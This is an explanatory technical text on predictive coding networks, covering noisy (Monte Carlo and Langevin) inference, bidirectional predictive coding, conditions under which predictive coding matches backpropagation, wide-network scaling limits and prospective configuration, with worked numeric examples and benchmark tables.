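In the earlier example, $z$ has prior mean 1, the output weight is 2 and the observation is 4. The best encoder outputs $m = 1.8$ and $v = 0.2$. The reconstruction term is then 1.40 and the KL term is 0.72. Their sum, 2.12, is the exact negative log probability of the observation.

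A PCN fits the latent activities to each image separately but discards their uncertainty. A VAE keeps the uncertainty but uses a single encoder for every image, so its estimate for any one image may be poor. This could partly explain why PCNs are better at reconstruction and VAEs usually give better probabilities. The VAE also infers its codes in one pass, but its training depends on the non-local derivatives that predictive coding was meant to avoid.

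### Adding noise to inference

Monte Carlo predictive coding restores the variance without an encoder. Oliviers and colleagues add random noise to each activity update:

$$x_l \leftarrow x_l - \beta\,\frac{\partial E}{\partial x_l} + \sqrt{2\beta}\,\xi_l, \qquad \xi_l \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I).$$

Here $E$ includes the prior on layer 0. The last term adds noise to ordinary inference, so the activities keep moving around the low-energy region instead of settling at a single point. They visit each state roughly in proportion to its posterior probability. This procedure is known as Langevin dynamics. The factor $\sqrt{2\beta}$ scales the noise relative to the gradient so that the activities have the same spread as the posterior.

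The balance is exact only for infinitesimal steps. In the example just given, noisy inference with $\beta = 0.01$ gives the correct mean and a variance of 0.205 instead of 0.2. With $\beta = 0.1$ the variance is 0.267, a third too large.

The weight update is the usual product of error and activity, averaged over many noisy steps:

$$\Delta W_l = \frac{\alpha}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S}\big[f'(a_l^{(s)})\odot\epsilon_l^{(s)}\big]\big(x_{l-1}^{(s)}\big)^{\top}.$$

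Averaging over the noisy activities supplies the missing weight decay automatically. In the example, the exact gradient for the output weight is 0.32, and a point estimate gives 0.72. Averaging gives 0.31 with the smaller step size and 0.19 with the larger one. With small steps and enough samples, this is expectation-maximisation with a sampled posterior, and Oliviers and colleagues prove that it leads to a local optimum of the probability of the data. In their one-unit experiment, the weight converged to the correct value.

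All of this stays local, because each unit needs only its own source of noise and a synapse that changes slowly averages over the fluctuations by itself. To generate data, one unclamps layer $L$ and applies the same noisy updates to it. Its activities then move through images that are likely under the model.

The noise also lets a network represent ambiguity. When Oliviers and colleagues hid half of a digit, standard inference settled on one interpretation, whereas noisy inference moved between several. Recordings from the visual cortex of cats show that neural activity becomes less variable when a stimulus appears. A standard PCN has no lasting variability, so it cannot reproduce this effect. The noisy network does, because an input narrows the range of plausible latent states.

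They then trained networks with three latent layers on MNIST and compared them with a deep latent Gaussian model, a relative of the VAE with several latent layers. They measured sample quality with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares generated and real images using features from a pretrained network. Lower values are better in every column.

| Training method | FID | Negative log probability of test images | Error in filling in hidden pixels |
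|---|---|---|---|
| Standard predictive coding | 115.2 | 168.9 | 0.087 |
| Monte Carlo predictive coding | 60.6 | 144.6 | 0.083 |
| Deep latent Gaussian model (backpropagation) | 45.4 | 126.0 | 0.120 |

Standard predictive coding and the version with added noise were almost equally good at filling in pixels, but the noise nearly halved the FID (lower is better). The model trained by backpropagation generated the best samples but was the worst at filling in pixels. Standard predictive coding did badly even though Oliviers and colleagues used weight decay to limit the growth of its weights.

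The benchmark by Pinchetti and colleagues gives a more favourable comparison. On MNIST, Monte Carlo predictive coding had a better FID than a VAE, 2.5 against 4.2, but the VAE had the better inception score, 7.9 against 7.1. The inception score is high when a classifier can label each sample with confidence and the samples cover many classes. The FID values are on a different scale from those in the table, so they are comparable only within each study. Together, the results suggest that on digits, noisy PCNs can come close to comparable models trained by backpropagation, with no clear winner.

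The method is slow. For MNIST, the activities settled without noise for up to 250 steps, then took 50 noisy steps to reach the right distribution and 100 more to sample from it. Oliviers and colleagues found that a model with over 200 latent dimensions needed far more steps than one with a single dimension, and warn that this could limit the method in large networks. Their networks also had a fixed noise variance of 1 in every layer, so the one-unit model could not learn data with a variance below 1.

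### Samples of faces and photographs

Langevin predictive coding applies the same noisy update to larger images. In *Sample as you Infer*, Zahid, Guo and Fountas (2023) shorten inference by training an encoder to provide starting values for the latent variables. Noisy updates then refine these values, and the decoder learns from all the values produced along the way.

When Zahid and colleagues trained the encoder only to match the samples from noisy inference, its outputs got worse during training and the gradients exploded. The ordinary VAE objective worked better, and the average of the two objectives worked best. They also scaled the step for the latent variables by the recent size of the gradients, which made sample quality less sensitive to the chosen step size.

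The table compares the method with VAEs that had the same decoder, giving the FID after a number of passes through the training data. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers.

| Dataset | Langevin predictive coding, 15 passes | VAE, 15 passes | VAE, 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 39.6 | 53.9 | 44.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 113.3 | 183.2 | 145.9 |
| CelebA | 97.5 | 90.6 | 82.1 |

Langevin predictive coding had a better FID than VAEs on SVHN and CIFAR-10, even when the VAEs were trained for more than three times as many training passes. The VAE had the better FID on CelebA, although Langevin predictive coding produced sharper-looking faces that scored higher on two other measures of quality and variety. Even after allowing for its smaller number of passes, Langevin predictive coding took about 11 times as long to train as a VAE, or 7 times with the simpler encoder objective. Generating a sample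 takes the same amount of computation for both, since each needs one pass through the decoder.

None of these scores is good by current standards. Years ago, diffusion models, a leading type of image generator, reached an FID of about 2 on CIFAR-10. The VAEs in the comparison were also small and had only one layer of latent variables.

The CelebA images measured 64 by 64 pixels, the largest that any of these studies generated by sampling. But as Oliviers and colleagues point out, the model has a single latent layer and learns by backpropagation. The decoder between that layer and the pixels is an ordinary deep network, with no activities to infer. The faces are therefore evidence that noisy inference improves a generative model, but not that a multilayer PCN can learn to produce faces with local updates. The benchmark's PCNs did use local updates on CelebA, but they reconstructed faces they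 were given. The benchmark also generated samples with Monte Carlo predictive coding, but the ones it shows are of handwritten digits.

### Predictions in both directions

Without noise, a PCN trained to predict images from labels can produce only one image per class, while one trained to predict labels from images tends to produce nonsense when run in reverse.

Oliviers, Tang and Bogacz (2025), in *Bidirectional predictive coding*, combine the two. Let layer $L$ hold the image and layer 0 the label. The weights $W_l$ predict each layer from the one before it, and a separate set $V_l$ predicts in the reverse direction:

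$$E = \frac{\alpha_g}{2}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\|x_l - W_l f(x_{l-1})\|^2 + \frac{\alpha_d}{2}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\|x_{l-1} - V_l f(x_l)\|^2 .$$

The constants $\alpha_g$ and $\alpha_d$ set the importance of generating and classifying. Both sets of errors act on the same hidden activities, so a hidden state has low energy only if it fits the image and the label in both directions. All the updates remain local, but each hidden value unit now needs two error units.

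On MNIST and FashionMNIST, a single bidirectional network classified about as well as a purely discriminative PCN and produced class averages about as well as a purely generative one. The generative test was easy because it measured only the distance to the average image of each class, so a network that produced just one blurred image per class would do very well.

In a harder test, Oliviers and colleagues examined which images have low energy. They clamped a digit label, started the image layer from random values, and ran inference until the energy was as low as that of the best-fitting tenth of real test images. The bidirectional network's images had an FID of 44.4 and an inception score of 6.1. When a generative and a discriminative PCN were trained separately and then combined, the images had an FID of 140.5 and an inception score of 3.6, and many had noisy backgrounds and poorly formed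 digits. Sharing the hidden layers therefore made the low-energy images much more realistic.

The network's accuracy stayed high with up to 80% of the pixels missing, because it can fill in the gaps while it classifies. Ordinary classifiers, whether trained by predictive coding or backpropagation, became much less accurate once more than half the pixels were missing.

When trained without labels, the bidirectional network reconstructed CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images better than a generative PCN or hybrid predictive coding, an earlier design in which the reverse weights only set the starting activities for inference. Letting both sets of predictions shape the result throughout inference apparently helps when the number of steps is limited.

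The bidirectional energy is harder to interpret as a probability model, however. In a one-directional PCN, each layer's Gaussian integrates to 1, but this no longer holds when layers predict in both directions. For one latent unit and one output, with weights $w$ and $v$, no activation functions and both constants equal to 1, the integral of $e^{-E}$ is $2\pi/|1-wv|$. This depends on the weights, but training lowers $E$ without correcting for it, so low energy is a less reliable sign of high probability. If $wv = 1$, so that the two predictions are exact inverses, every point on the line $y = wz$ has zero energy and the model defines no distribution.

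The generative and discriminative errors also have to be balanced. Oliviers and colleagues had to give the discriminative errors more weight, because the generative errors are larger. *Cross-Entropy Is Load-Bearing* (2026) reports that in a small bidirectional convolutional network, with the generative constant chosen by calibration, almost all of the energy came from classification and less than 1% from the generative errors.

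## When predictive coding computes the same gradients as backpropagation

The errors in a settled predictive coding network follow the same kind of backward recursion as the derivatives in backpropagation, but the two methods usually change the weights differently. Freezing the predictions or timing the updates precisely makes the weight changes identical, but removes most of the original inference phase. According to a 2026 result, the two methods nearly agree without changes to inference when the network is much wider than it is deep.

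### The same recursion at different activities

Once the activities stop moving, the two pulls on each hidden unit cancel, so

$$\epsilon_l^* = W_{l+1}^{\top}\big[f'(a_{l+1}^*)\odot\epsilon_{l+1}^*\big], \qquad l = 1,\dots,L-1 .$$

The stars mark equilibrium values. Backpropagation's derivatives $\delta_l$ obey the same equation without the stars. (They have the opposite sign, because $\epsilon_L$ is the target minus the prediction and $\delta_L$ is the reverse, but the weight updates allow for this.)

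Backpropagation uses the activities from the forward pass, which depend only on the input, while predictive coding uses activities that the label has already shifted. The shift changes the output error that starts the recursion, the slopes of the activation functions, and the activity that multiplies each error in the weight update.

In the example with one latent unit, the forward pass gives $z = 1$ and an output error of 2. Backpropagation changes $w_2$ in proportion to $2 \times 1 = 2$ and $w_1$ in proportion to $2 \times w_2 \times x = 4$. At equilibrium, where $z = 1.8$, the predictive coding values are 0.72 for $w_2$ and 0.8 for $w_1$. The ratio of the $w_1$ change to the $w_2$ change is 2 under backpropagation and about 1.1 under predictive coding, so the two update directions are about 15 degrees apart. A higher learning rate could make up for the smaller size of the predictive coding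 update, but not for the difference in direction.

Robert Rosenbaum explains why this mismatch is normal in *On the relationship between predictive coding and backpropagation* (2022). The chain rule combines the derivatives of successive layers into a derivative of the whole network only if each layer's activity equals its prediction. But if that were true at equilibrium, all the hidden errors would be zero. Rosenbaum concludes that the standard algorithm matches backpropagation exactly only where the gradient is zero.

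Rosenbaum trained a five-layer convolutional network on MNIST, an easy task, and predictive coding with 20 inference steps was about as accurate as backpropagation despite the mismatch. Even after more than 100 steps, its weight changes were similar to backpropagation's in the last two layers but still very different in the first two. On CIFAR-10, a six-layer network failed to train with the standard algorithm, and its loss kept rising.

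### Keeping the activities near the forward pass

Whittington and Bogacz's original result applies when the label barely moves the hidden activities. One way to arrange this is to give the output error a low precision $p$, so that the energy in the example becomes

$$E = \tfrac12(z-1)^2 + \tfrac12\,p\,(4-2z)^2 .$$

The latent unit now settles at $z = (1+8p)/(1+4p)$. After dividing by $p$, the weight changes are

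$$\frac{\Delta w_1}{p} \propto \frac{4}{1+4p}, \qquad \frac{\Delta w_2}{p} \propto \frac{2\,(1+8p)}{(1+4p)^2} .$$

With $p = 1$ these are the usual 0.8 and 0.72. With $p = 0.1$ they are 2.86 and 1.84. With $p = 0.01$ they are 3.85 and 2.00, close to backpropagation's 4 and 2.

Other sources describe the same condition in different terms. *On the Infinite Width and Depth Limits of Predictive Coding Networks* describes it as an output energy much larger than the energies of the other layers. Millidge (2023), in *Thoughts on future of PC*, describes it as prediction errors that shrink exponentially with depth. In the example with $p = 0.01$, the output error is 1.92 and the hidden error is only 0.04.

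A target close to the prediction also keeps the activities near the forward pass. If $y$ is 2.02 instead of 4, $z$ settles at 1.008. The weight changes are then about 0.008 and 0.004, compared with 0.04 and 0.02 for backpropagation. Their direction is almost the same as backpropagation's, but they are five times too small, which a larger learning rate can correct. With several outputs, however, settling can shrink some combinations of output errors more than others, so the direction can be wrong even when every error is tiny. A low output precision avoids this problem.

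The drawback of a small $p$ is a weak teaching signal. With $p = 0.01$, the learning rate has to be 100 times larger, and even a little noise in the error units could obscure a hidden error of 0.04.

### Freezing the predictions

Predictive coding also produces backpropagation's values if the predictions stay fixed while the activities settle. This modification is usually credited to Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley's 2020 paper, *Predictive Coding Approximates Backprop along Arbitrary Computation Graphs*. The July 2020 version presents the agreement as holding at ordinary equilibria. Its proof replaces the derivative of a layer's prediction with the derivative of the layer's activity, which is valid only if the two are equal. The example contradicts this result, because its hidden error settles at 0.8 instead of backpropagation's value of 4. In a later review, Millidge and colleagues state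 the missing condition and call it the fixed prediction assumption.

The modified algorithm first runs a forward pass and stores the resulting activities $\hat{x}_l$ and total inputs $\hat{a}_l$. Each hidden error is then the distance from the stored value, $\epsilon_l = x_l - \hat{x}_l$, and the output error stays at $y - \hat{x}_L$ throughout. The activities follow

$$x_l \leftarrow x_l + \beta\Big(-\epsilon_l + W_{l+1}^{\top}\big[f'(\hat{a}_{l+1})\odot\epsilon_{l+1}\big]\Big).$$

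Once the errors stop changing, they satisfy backpropagation's recursion, with every term, including the slopes of the activation functions, evaluated at the forward-pass values. The weight update also uses the activities stored from the forward pass, so it is exactly the same as backpropagation's.

In the example, the output error stays at 2 and pushes $z$ upwards until the hidden error reaches $2 \times 2 = 4$. The weight changes are therefore 4 and 2, the same as in backpropagation. But $z$ is now 5, which predicts an output of 10 when the target is 4. The original energy has risen from 2 at the forward pass to 26, whereas ordinary inference would have lowered it to 0.4. The activities no longer estimate a hidden cause and only hold the derivatives, as offsets from the stored values. Rosenbaum points out that deriving predictive coding from variational inference does not produce the fixed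 prediction assumption.

In return, the method works with loss functions other than the squared error and on any computation graph, a diagram that breaks a program down into elementary differentiable operations. Each operation's output gets its own error unit. At equilibrium, this unit's error is the sum of the errors of all the operations that use the output, each multiplied by that operation's derivative with respect to the output.

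Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley used predictive coding to train convolutional networks on SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They also trained two recurrent networks, which process a sequence one element at a time. One predicted the national origin of a name from its letters, and the other predicted the next character in the works of Shakespeare. In every case, the results were practically indistinguishable from those of backpropagation.

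Predictive coding needed much more computation than backpropagation, since each inference step takes about as much as a backward pass. The convolutional networks needed about 100 steps per weight update, and the Shakespeare network needed 200. With the number of steps fixed at 200, the distance from the true gradient grew roughly in proportion to sequence length.

The updates are also less clearly local in these architectures. A convolutional network applies the same weights at every position in an image, so each weight change adds up contributions from the whole image. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley suggest giving each position its own weights. Their recurrent networks had to store a whole sequence of predictions and errors before changing any weights, and they leave that problem open.

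The 2020 paper proposed that learned precisions could generalise backpropagation to account for uncertainty throughout a network, but Rosenbaum shows that precisions in the hidden layers have no effect on the weight changes once the predictions are frozen. If the hidden error in the example has a precision of 4, it settles at 1 instead of 4, so the precision-weighted error, which drives learning, is still 4. Only the precision of the output affects the weight changes.

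### One inference step per layer

Song, Lukasiewicz, Xu and Bogacz achieved exact agreement with backpropagation in 2020 without explicitly freezing anything. Their algorithm, zero-divergence inference learning (Z-IL), starts from a forward pass and uses an inference step size of 1. It updates each weight matrix once, when the first non-zero error reaches the layer that the matrix predicts.

1. Before any inference, the output error is the same as in backpropagation. The last weight matrix, $W_L$, gets its update from this error and the forward-pass activities.
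2. The first inference step moves layer $L-1$ by exactly the amount that backpropagation would compute for it. The layer's prediction has not changed, because layer $L-2$ has not moved. Its error is therefore correct, and $W_{L-1}$ gets its update.
3. The next step does the same for layer $L-2$, and so on back to $W_1$, which gets its update after $L-1$ steps.

In the example, $w_2$ should change by 2 at the start. One step with $\beta = 1$ then moves $z$ from 1 to 5, which gives a hidden error of 4 and the correct change for $w_1$. This result depends on stopping after one step, because $\beta = 1$ exceeds the largest stable step size in this example, 0.4, and a second step would send $z$ to $-11$. Z-IL reads each error before this instability can affect it.

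*Predictive Coding as a Neuromorphic Alternative to Backpropagation* (2023) reports that removing any one of the three requirements (the forward pass, the step size and the timing) destroys the equivalence. If the step size $\beta$ is below 1, the error is multiplied by $\beta$ at every layer on its way back. *Predictive Coding Can Do Exact Backpropagation on Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks* (2021) explains that this would be a variant of backpropagation in which each layer has its own learning rate. With $\beta = 0.1$, for example, $w_1$ changes by 0.4 and $w_2$ still changes by 2.

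Timing is harder in branching networks because errors that travel along paths of different lengths arrive at different steps. *Reverse Differentiation via Predictive Coding* (2021) compares a single weight update by Z-IL with one by backpropagation on five models. The updates were identical for three models and differed greatly for the other two. According to van Zwol and colleagues, later versions of Z-IL match backpropagation exactly on any computation graph.

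Z-IL is much faster than methods that wait for equilibrium. Millidge and colleagues describe it as almost as efficient as backpropagation, but note that it needs complex control logic to synchronise the updates. A later variant triggers each update automatically.

The table compares all these methods on the example. The changes in the low-precision row are after division by $p$.

| Method | Value of $z$ when $w_1$ changes | Change in $w_1$ | Change in $w_2$ |
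|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Standard predictive coding | 1.8 | 0.8 | 0.72 |
| Output precision 0.01 | 1.04 | 3.85 | 2.00 |
| Frozen predictions | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Z-IL | 5 | 4 | 2 |

### Backpropagation with extra steps

Frozen predictions and Z-IL are closely related. With frozen predictions and a step size of 1, the old error cancels out of the activity update, leaving

$$\epsilon_l \leftarrow W_{l+1}^{\top}\big[f'(\hat{a}_{l+1})\odot\epsilon_{l+1}\big].$$

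Rosenbaum calls the algorithm "just backpropagation with extra steps" and proves that $L$ inference steps are enough to make every error exact. In those steps, each hidden error changes only once, from zero to its final value. Most of the computation therefore has no effect, and removing it leaves the ordinary backward pass.

The timings fit this description. For the MNIST network, training took 8 seconds with backpropagation, 29 seconds with frozen predictions and 20 small steps, and 13 seconds with a step size of 1 and $L$ steps. For the larger CIFAR-10 network, the times were 58, 848 and 300 seconds, respectively. *Predictive Coding as a Neuromorphic Alternative to Backpropagation* also finds that Z-IL cannot be faster than backpropagation.

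The equivalence weakens the argument that these methods are more biologically plausible than backpropagation. *Predictive Coding Can Do Exact Backpropagation on Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks* takes the agreement as evidence that backpropagation can be biologically plausible. Rosenbaum concludes more cautiously that any neural machinery able to run predictive coding with frozen predictions could also run backpropagation directly. The frozen-prediction version still needs return weights that match the forward weights, and each unit has to remember its forward-pass activity while its current activity changes.

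When predictive coding computes exactly the same gradients as backpropagation, each prediction error equals a derivative of the loss, so it measures how strongly a unit's activity affects the loss rather than how surprising that activity is. Rosenbaum examined these errors in VGG-19, a 19-layer image classifier trained by backpropagation. When a photograph of a triceratops was paired with the correct label, which matched the network's output, the errors were largest at the triceratops. Errors were much larger overall, though, when the label contradicted the network's output. Ordinary predictive coding produced broadly similar errors in these examples. Rosenbaum checked only a few photographs, but the results give some reason not to assume that large errors in a trained classifier show what is unexpected.

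### The equilibrated energy of a linear network

Standard predictive coding, with nothing frozen, has an exact description when the network is linear. Suppose that it also has a single output. Each layer is its prediction plus its error, $x_l = W_l x_{l-1} + \epsilon_l$. Substituting each layer into the next gives

$$y = \hat{y} + \sum_{l=1}^{L-1} m_l\,\epsilon_l + \epsilon_L, \qquad m_l = W_L W_{L-1}\cdots W_{l+1},$$

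where $\hat{y}$ is the output of the forward pass. The row vector $m_l$ is the product of all the weights downstream of layer $l$, and it gives the effect of that layer's units on the output.

The errors therefore have to account for the whole gap $y - \hat{y}$ between them. They can divide it up in many ways, and inference finds the division with the smallest sum of squares. This is a standard least-squares problem, with the solution

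$$\epsilon_l^* = \frac{m_l^{\top}(y-\hat{y})}{s}, \qquad \epsilon_L^* = \frac{y-\hat{y}}{s}, \qquad s = 1 + \sum_{l=1}^{L-1}\|m_l\|^2 .$$

Adding up the squares gives the equilibrated energy:

$$E^* = \frac{1}{s}\cdot\tfrac12(y-\hat{y})^2 = \frac{\mathcal{L}}{s},$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the squared-error loss. In the example, the only downstream product is $w_2 = 2$, so $s = 1 + 4 = 5$. The loss at the forward pass is 2, and $2/5 = 0.4$, the energy that inference reached step by step.

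Apart from its sign, $m_l^{\top}(y - \hat{y})$ is the derivative that backpropagation computes for layer $l$, so every equilibrium error is backpropagation's error divided by the same number, $s$. In the example, 4 and 2 become 0.8 and 0.4. The first weight matrix has a clamped input, so its change is exactly backpropagation's divided by $s$. The mismatch with backpropagation arises because the inputs to later matrices moved during inference. The change in $w_2$ is $0.4 \times 1.8$ instead of $0.4 \times 1$.

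Differentiating $E^*$ shows the same thing in terms of the weights:

$$\nabla E^* = \frac{\nabla\mathcal{L}}{s} - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{s^2}\,\nabla s .$$

The first term is a scaled-down version of backpropagation's gradient. The second pushes towards larger weights because the posterior variance is left out. For $w_2$, the two terms contribute 0.4 and 0.32 to the downhill change, for a total of 0.72. The two methods agree only as $s$ approaches 1 and the second term becomes negligible.

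With several outputs, a matrix takes the place of $s$, and nonlinear networks have no general formula of this kind.

### Networks much wider than deep

Every hidden layer adds a positive term to $s$, so $s$ could be far from 1 in a large network. Its size depends on the parameterisation, which is the rule for how the initial weights, the layer outputs and the learning rate scale with the network's size. *On the Infinite Width and Depth Limits of Predictive Coding Networks* (Innocenti, Achour and Bogacz, 2026) studies this dependence.

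They set three requirements for a network whose hidden layers each have $N$ units, as $N$ becomes very large. The total inputs to the units must neither vanish nor explode at the start of training. During training, the network's output must change at a rate that does not depend on $N$. The hidden activities must also change at a rate that does not depend on $N$, because otherwise the network learns almost nothing new in its hidden layers (lazy learning).

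The table shows how three common parameterisations scale the layers after the first.

| Parameterisation | Initial variance of each weight | Factor on each layer's input | Extra factor on the output | Learning rate | Result as $N$ grows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | $1/N$ | 1 | 1 | Constant | Output changes explode |
| Neural tangent kernel | 1 | $1/\sqrt{N}$ | 1 | Constant | Stable but lazy |
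| Mean-field | 1 | $1/\sqrt{N}$ | $1/\sqrt{N}$ | Proportional to $N$ | Stable, hidden layers learn |

Most PCNs use the standard parameterisation, the default in software such as PyTorch. Its outputs are well behaved at first, but in a network of width $N$, a single update changes all $N$ output weights, and each change moves the output in the same direction. The total change in the output is therefore proportional to $N$. Innocenti and colleagues show that this problem occurs in predictive coding as well as backpropagation, so at a fixed learning rate the outputs of standard PCNs grow without bound as the width increases.

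Their first theorem is that, in linear networks at activity equilibrium, exactly the same parameterisations meet all three requirements under predictive coding as under backpropagation. Ishikawa and colleagues had already shown in 2024 that at least one parameterisation makes a linear PCN match backpropagation. The new theorem covers every scaling by powers of $N$ within the family studied, but it does not cover other families or other definitions of stable learning.

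Agreement with backpropagation follows from these scalings. Take one hidden layer with the mean-field parameterisation. The two factors together divide each output weight by $\gamma_0 N$, where $\gamma_0$ is a constant that controls how strongly the hidden layer learns. The $N$ squared weights add up to about $N$ before this division, so

$$s \approx 1 + \frac{N}{\gamma_0^2N^2} = 1 + \frac{1}{\gamma_0^2N} .$$

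With $\gamma_0 = 1$ and 1,000 hidden units, $s$ is about 1.001. Under the standard parameterisation, the squared output weights sum to about 1 at initialisation at any width, so $s$ stays near 2. A wide network can also have $s$ well above 1 if $\gamma_0$ is small. With $\gamma_0 = 0.1$ and 100 hidden units, $s$ is about 2.

This result is closely related to Whittington and Bogacz's condition. In a linear network, the output error accounts for a fraction $1/s$ of the equilibrated energy. That fraction is 20% in the example but 99.9% when $s = 1.001$. A very wide network can meet the target with tiny shifts in its hidden activities, so the activities stay close to their forward-pass values without any special output precision.

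Depth works in the opposite direction, because each additional layer contributes to $s$. To study deep networks, Innocenti and colleagues use residual connections, which add each layer's output to its input and so help signals to survive many layers. For stable learning, the added part has to shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{L}$, for predictive coding as for backpropagation. With this scaling,

$$\frac{\|\nabla E^* - \nabla\mathcal{L}\|}{\|\nabla\mathcal{L}\|} = O\!\left(\frac{L}{N}\right),$$

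provided the loss gradient itself does not vanish. The relative difference between the two gradients shrinks at least as fast as depth divided by width. Doubling both leaves the bound unchanged, so making a network larger does not bring the methods together unless it also becomes relatively wider. For linear networks without residual connections, the corresponding bound is $O(1/N)$ at a fixed depth.

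### Tests on convolutional networks and transformers

Innocenti and colleagues first trained linear networks directly on the formula for $E^*$, so that incomplete inference could not affect the results. On CIFAR-10, the gradients of wide, shallow residual networks pointed in almost the same direction as backpropagation's. These experiments test the scaling argument but do not include the inference phase.

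The nonlinear experiments all ran actual inference and used Adam, residual connections and versions of the parameterisation adapted by analogy from the linear theory.

| Network | Data | Depth | Inference steps per weight update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, tanh | CIFAR-10 | 32 layers | 100,000 |
| Convolutional, tanh | ImageNet | 10 layers | 200 |
| Transformer | Shakespeare, one character at a time | 12 blocks | 800 |

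The cosine similarity between the two methods' gradients is 1 when they point in exactly the same direction. It came close to 1 for all three architectures when the network was much wider than deep and the activities seemed to have settled. This is good evidence that the result does not depend on linearity, a squared-error loss or plain gradient descent. Cosine similarity ignores differences in the gradients' size, but this matters less with Adam, which largely cancels their overall scale.

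The experiments provide much less evidence on whether predictive coding can train large models. Each run lasted only 100 weight updates. With 128 images per batch, the convolutional network processed 12,800 images, about 1% of the ImageNet training set. Its widest version had only 32 channels per layer, very few for this dataset. None of the networks trained to convergence, so nobody yet knows whether small differences between the gradients would build up over a full training run, or what accuracy the networks would reach.

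The agreement also depended on the architecture. Fully connected networks without residual connections lost the agreement at 32 layers, however wide they were, because their forward pass becomes unstable with depth. The transformers had no layer normalisation, a standard component that rescales the activities within each layer. When Innocenti and colleagues included it, the gradients no longer converged even at large width, perhaps because the normalisation interfered with inference. The transformer is also not a fully local learning system, because attention compares every position in the text with every other.

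In *Can We Scale Predictive Coding?*, a blog post about the paper, Innocenti argues that the result is promising for large language models, whose width is usually at least ten times their depth. Once the activities settle, all layers of a PCN can update their weights at the same time, so training could in principle be faster by a factor of roughly the depth. That would require very fast inference, but the deepest networks in these tests took up to 100,000 steps to settle. Innocenti expects that beating backpropagation would require analogue hardware that settles physically.

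The post also compares these networks with the brain, which has around 10,000 synapses per neuron and six cortical layers. The comparison is loose. Signals usually pass through several cortical areas, each with six layers, so six is not the depth of the whole network. The theorem assumes linear units and a particular scaling of the weights, and neither has been established for cortical circuits.

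As predictive coding's gradients approach those of backpropagation, any benefit to machine learning from computing different gradients must shrink. Such a benefit could remain in narrower networks or under a parameterisation that this analysis does not cover.

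## How its weight updates differ from backpropagation, and whether that helps

In very wide networks, predictive coding and backpropagation give nearly the same gradients. In narrow, deep ones, inference can move the hidden activities a long way before any weight changes. Earlier researchers mostly treated this movement as a side effect to suppress, but Song, Millidge and colleagues (2024) argue in *Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation* that it is the main advantage of predictive coding. There is good evidence that this movement reduces one kind of interference and makes learning more stable when a network sees one example at a time, but much weaker evidence that it leads to better trained networks.

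### Prospective configuration

Song and colleagues call the process prospective configuration. The activities first settle into a pattern that fits the target better, and the weights then change so that the network comes closer to producing this pattern by itself. In backpropagation, the weights change first and the activities change as a result. In the example with one latent unit, inference moves $z$ from 1 to 1.8 before any learning. After one weight update, the forward pass gives $z = 1.08$, so inference had already moved the activity in the same direction as learning.

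The paper illustrates the benefit with a bear that sees a river and expects to hear water and smell salmon. One day the bear smells salmon but hears nothing, perhaps because of an ear injury. It should stop expecting the sound and keep expecting the smell.

The corresponding network has one input, one hidden unit and two outputs, with every weight equal to 1. An input of 1 gives a prediction of 1 for both outputs, while the targets are 0 for the sound and 1 for the smell. Backpropagation sends the sound error back to the hidden unit and lowers the weight between the input and that unit. Both predictions depend on this weight, so the smell prediction falls too. A larger weight from the hidden unit to the smell output could compensate, but backpropagation leaves that weight unchanged because the smell error was zero on the forward pass.

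In a PCN, the hidden activity settles where the three pulls on it cancel:

$$(z-1) + (z-0) + (z-1) = 0, \qquad z = \tfrac{2}{3}.$$

The smell prediction is now $\tfrac23$, which is too low, so the smell output has an error of $\tfrac13$ and its weight increases. The table gives the weight changes for a small learning rate, before multiplying by that rate.

| | Backpropagation | Predictive coding |
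|---|---|---|
| Change in input weight | −1 | −0.33 |
| Change in sound weight | −1 | −0.44 |
| Change in smell weight | 0 | +0.22 |
| Change in sound prediction | −2 | −0.78 |
| Change in smell prediction | −1 | −0.11 |
| Smell lost per unit of sound corrected | 0.5 | 0.14 |

Predictive coding removes most, but not all, of the interference in this example. Song and colleagues measure interference by target alignment, the cosine of the angle between the change in the outputs and the direction from the outputs to the target. The alignment here is 0.89 for backpropagation and 0.99 for predictive coding.

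### Why interference shrinks, and when it doesn't

*Understanding Sample Efficiency in Predictive Coding* explains the effect for linear networks. Let $r = y - \hat{y}$ be the output error after a forward pass, $\hat{x}_l$ the forward-pass activities and $M_l$ the product of all the weights downstream of layer $l$, with $M_L = I$. A small backpropagation update changes the outputs by an amount proportional to

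$$\sum_{l=1}^{L} M_lM_l^{\top}\,r\,\big(\hat{x}_{l-1}^{\top}\hat{x}_{l-1}\big).$$

The bracket is only a number, but the matrix $M_lM_l^{\top}$ can turn $r$ in another direction. This is the source of the interference. For predictive coding, the change is proportional to

$$\sum_{l=1}^{L} M_lM_l^{\top}S^{-1}r\,\big(x_{l-1}^{*\top}\hat{x}_{l-1}\big), \qquad S = \sum_{l=1}^{L}M_lM_l^{\top}.$$

$S$ is the matrix that rescales the equilibrated energy when there are several outputs. If the bracket had the same value in every layer, the sum would reduce to $SS^{-1}r = r$, and the outputs would move straight towards the target. In the river example the brackets are 1 and $\tfrac23$, and this difference causes the remaining interference. Multiplying the learning rate of the output weights by 1.5 would remove it.

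The brackets stay similar across layers only if the activities stay roughly the same size. The table shows target alignment in linear networks with 512 units per layer under two random initialisations. One preserves the size of the activities, and the other, PyTorch's default, shrinks their squared size about threefold per layer.

| Hidden layers | Initialisation | Predictive coding | Backpropagation |
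|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Size-preserving | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| 12 | Size-preserving | 0.98 | 0.68 |
| 1 | PyTorch default | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| 8 | PyTorch default | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| 12 | PyTorch default | 0.16 | 0.46 |

With 12 hidden layers and the default initialisation, the results for predictive coding also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.52. Some of the brackets had become negative.

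The cancellation is no longer exact with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. In a linear network with two hidden layers of 256 units, trained on MNIST one image at a time, alignment was 0.95 for predictive coding and 0.98 for backpropagation. Computing the output error once and holding it fixed during inference raised predictive coding's alignment to 1.00.

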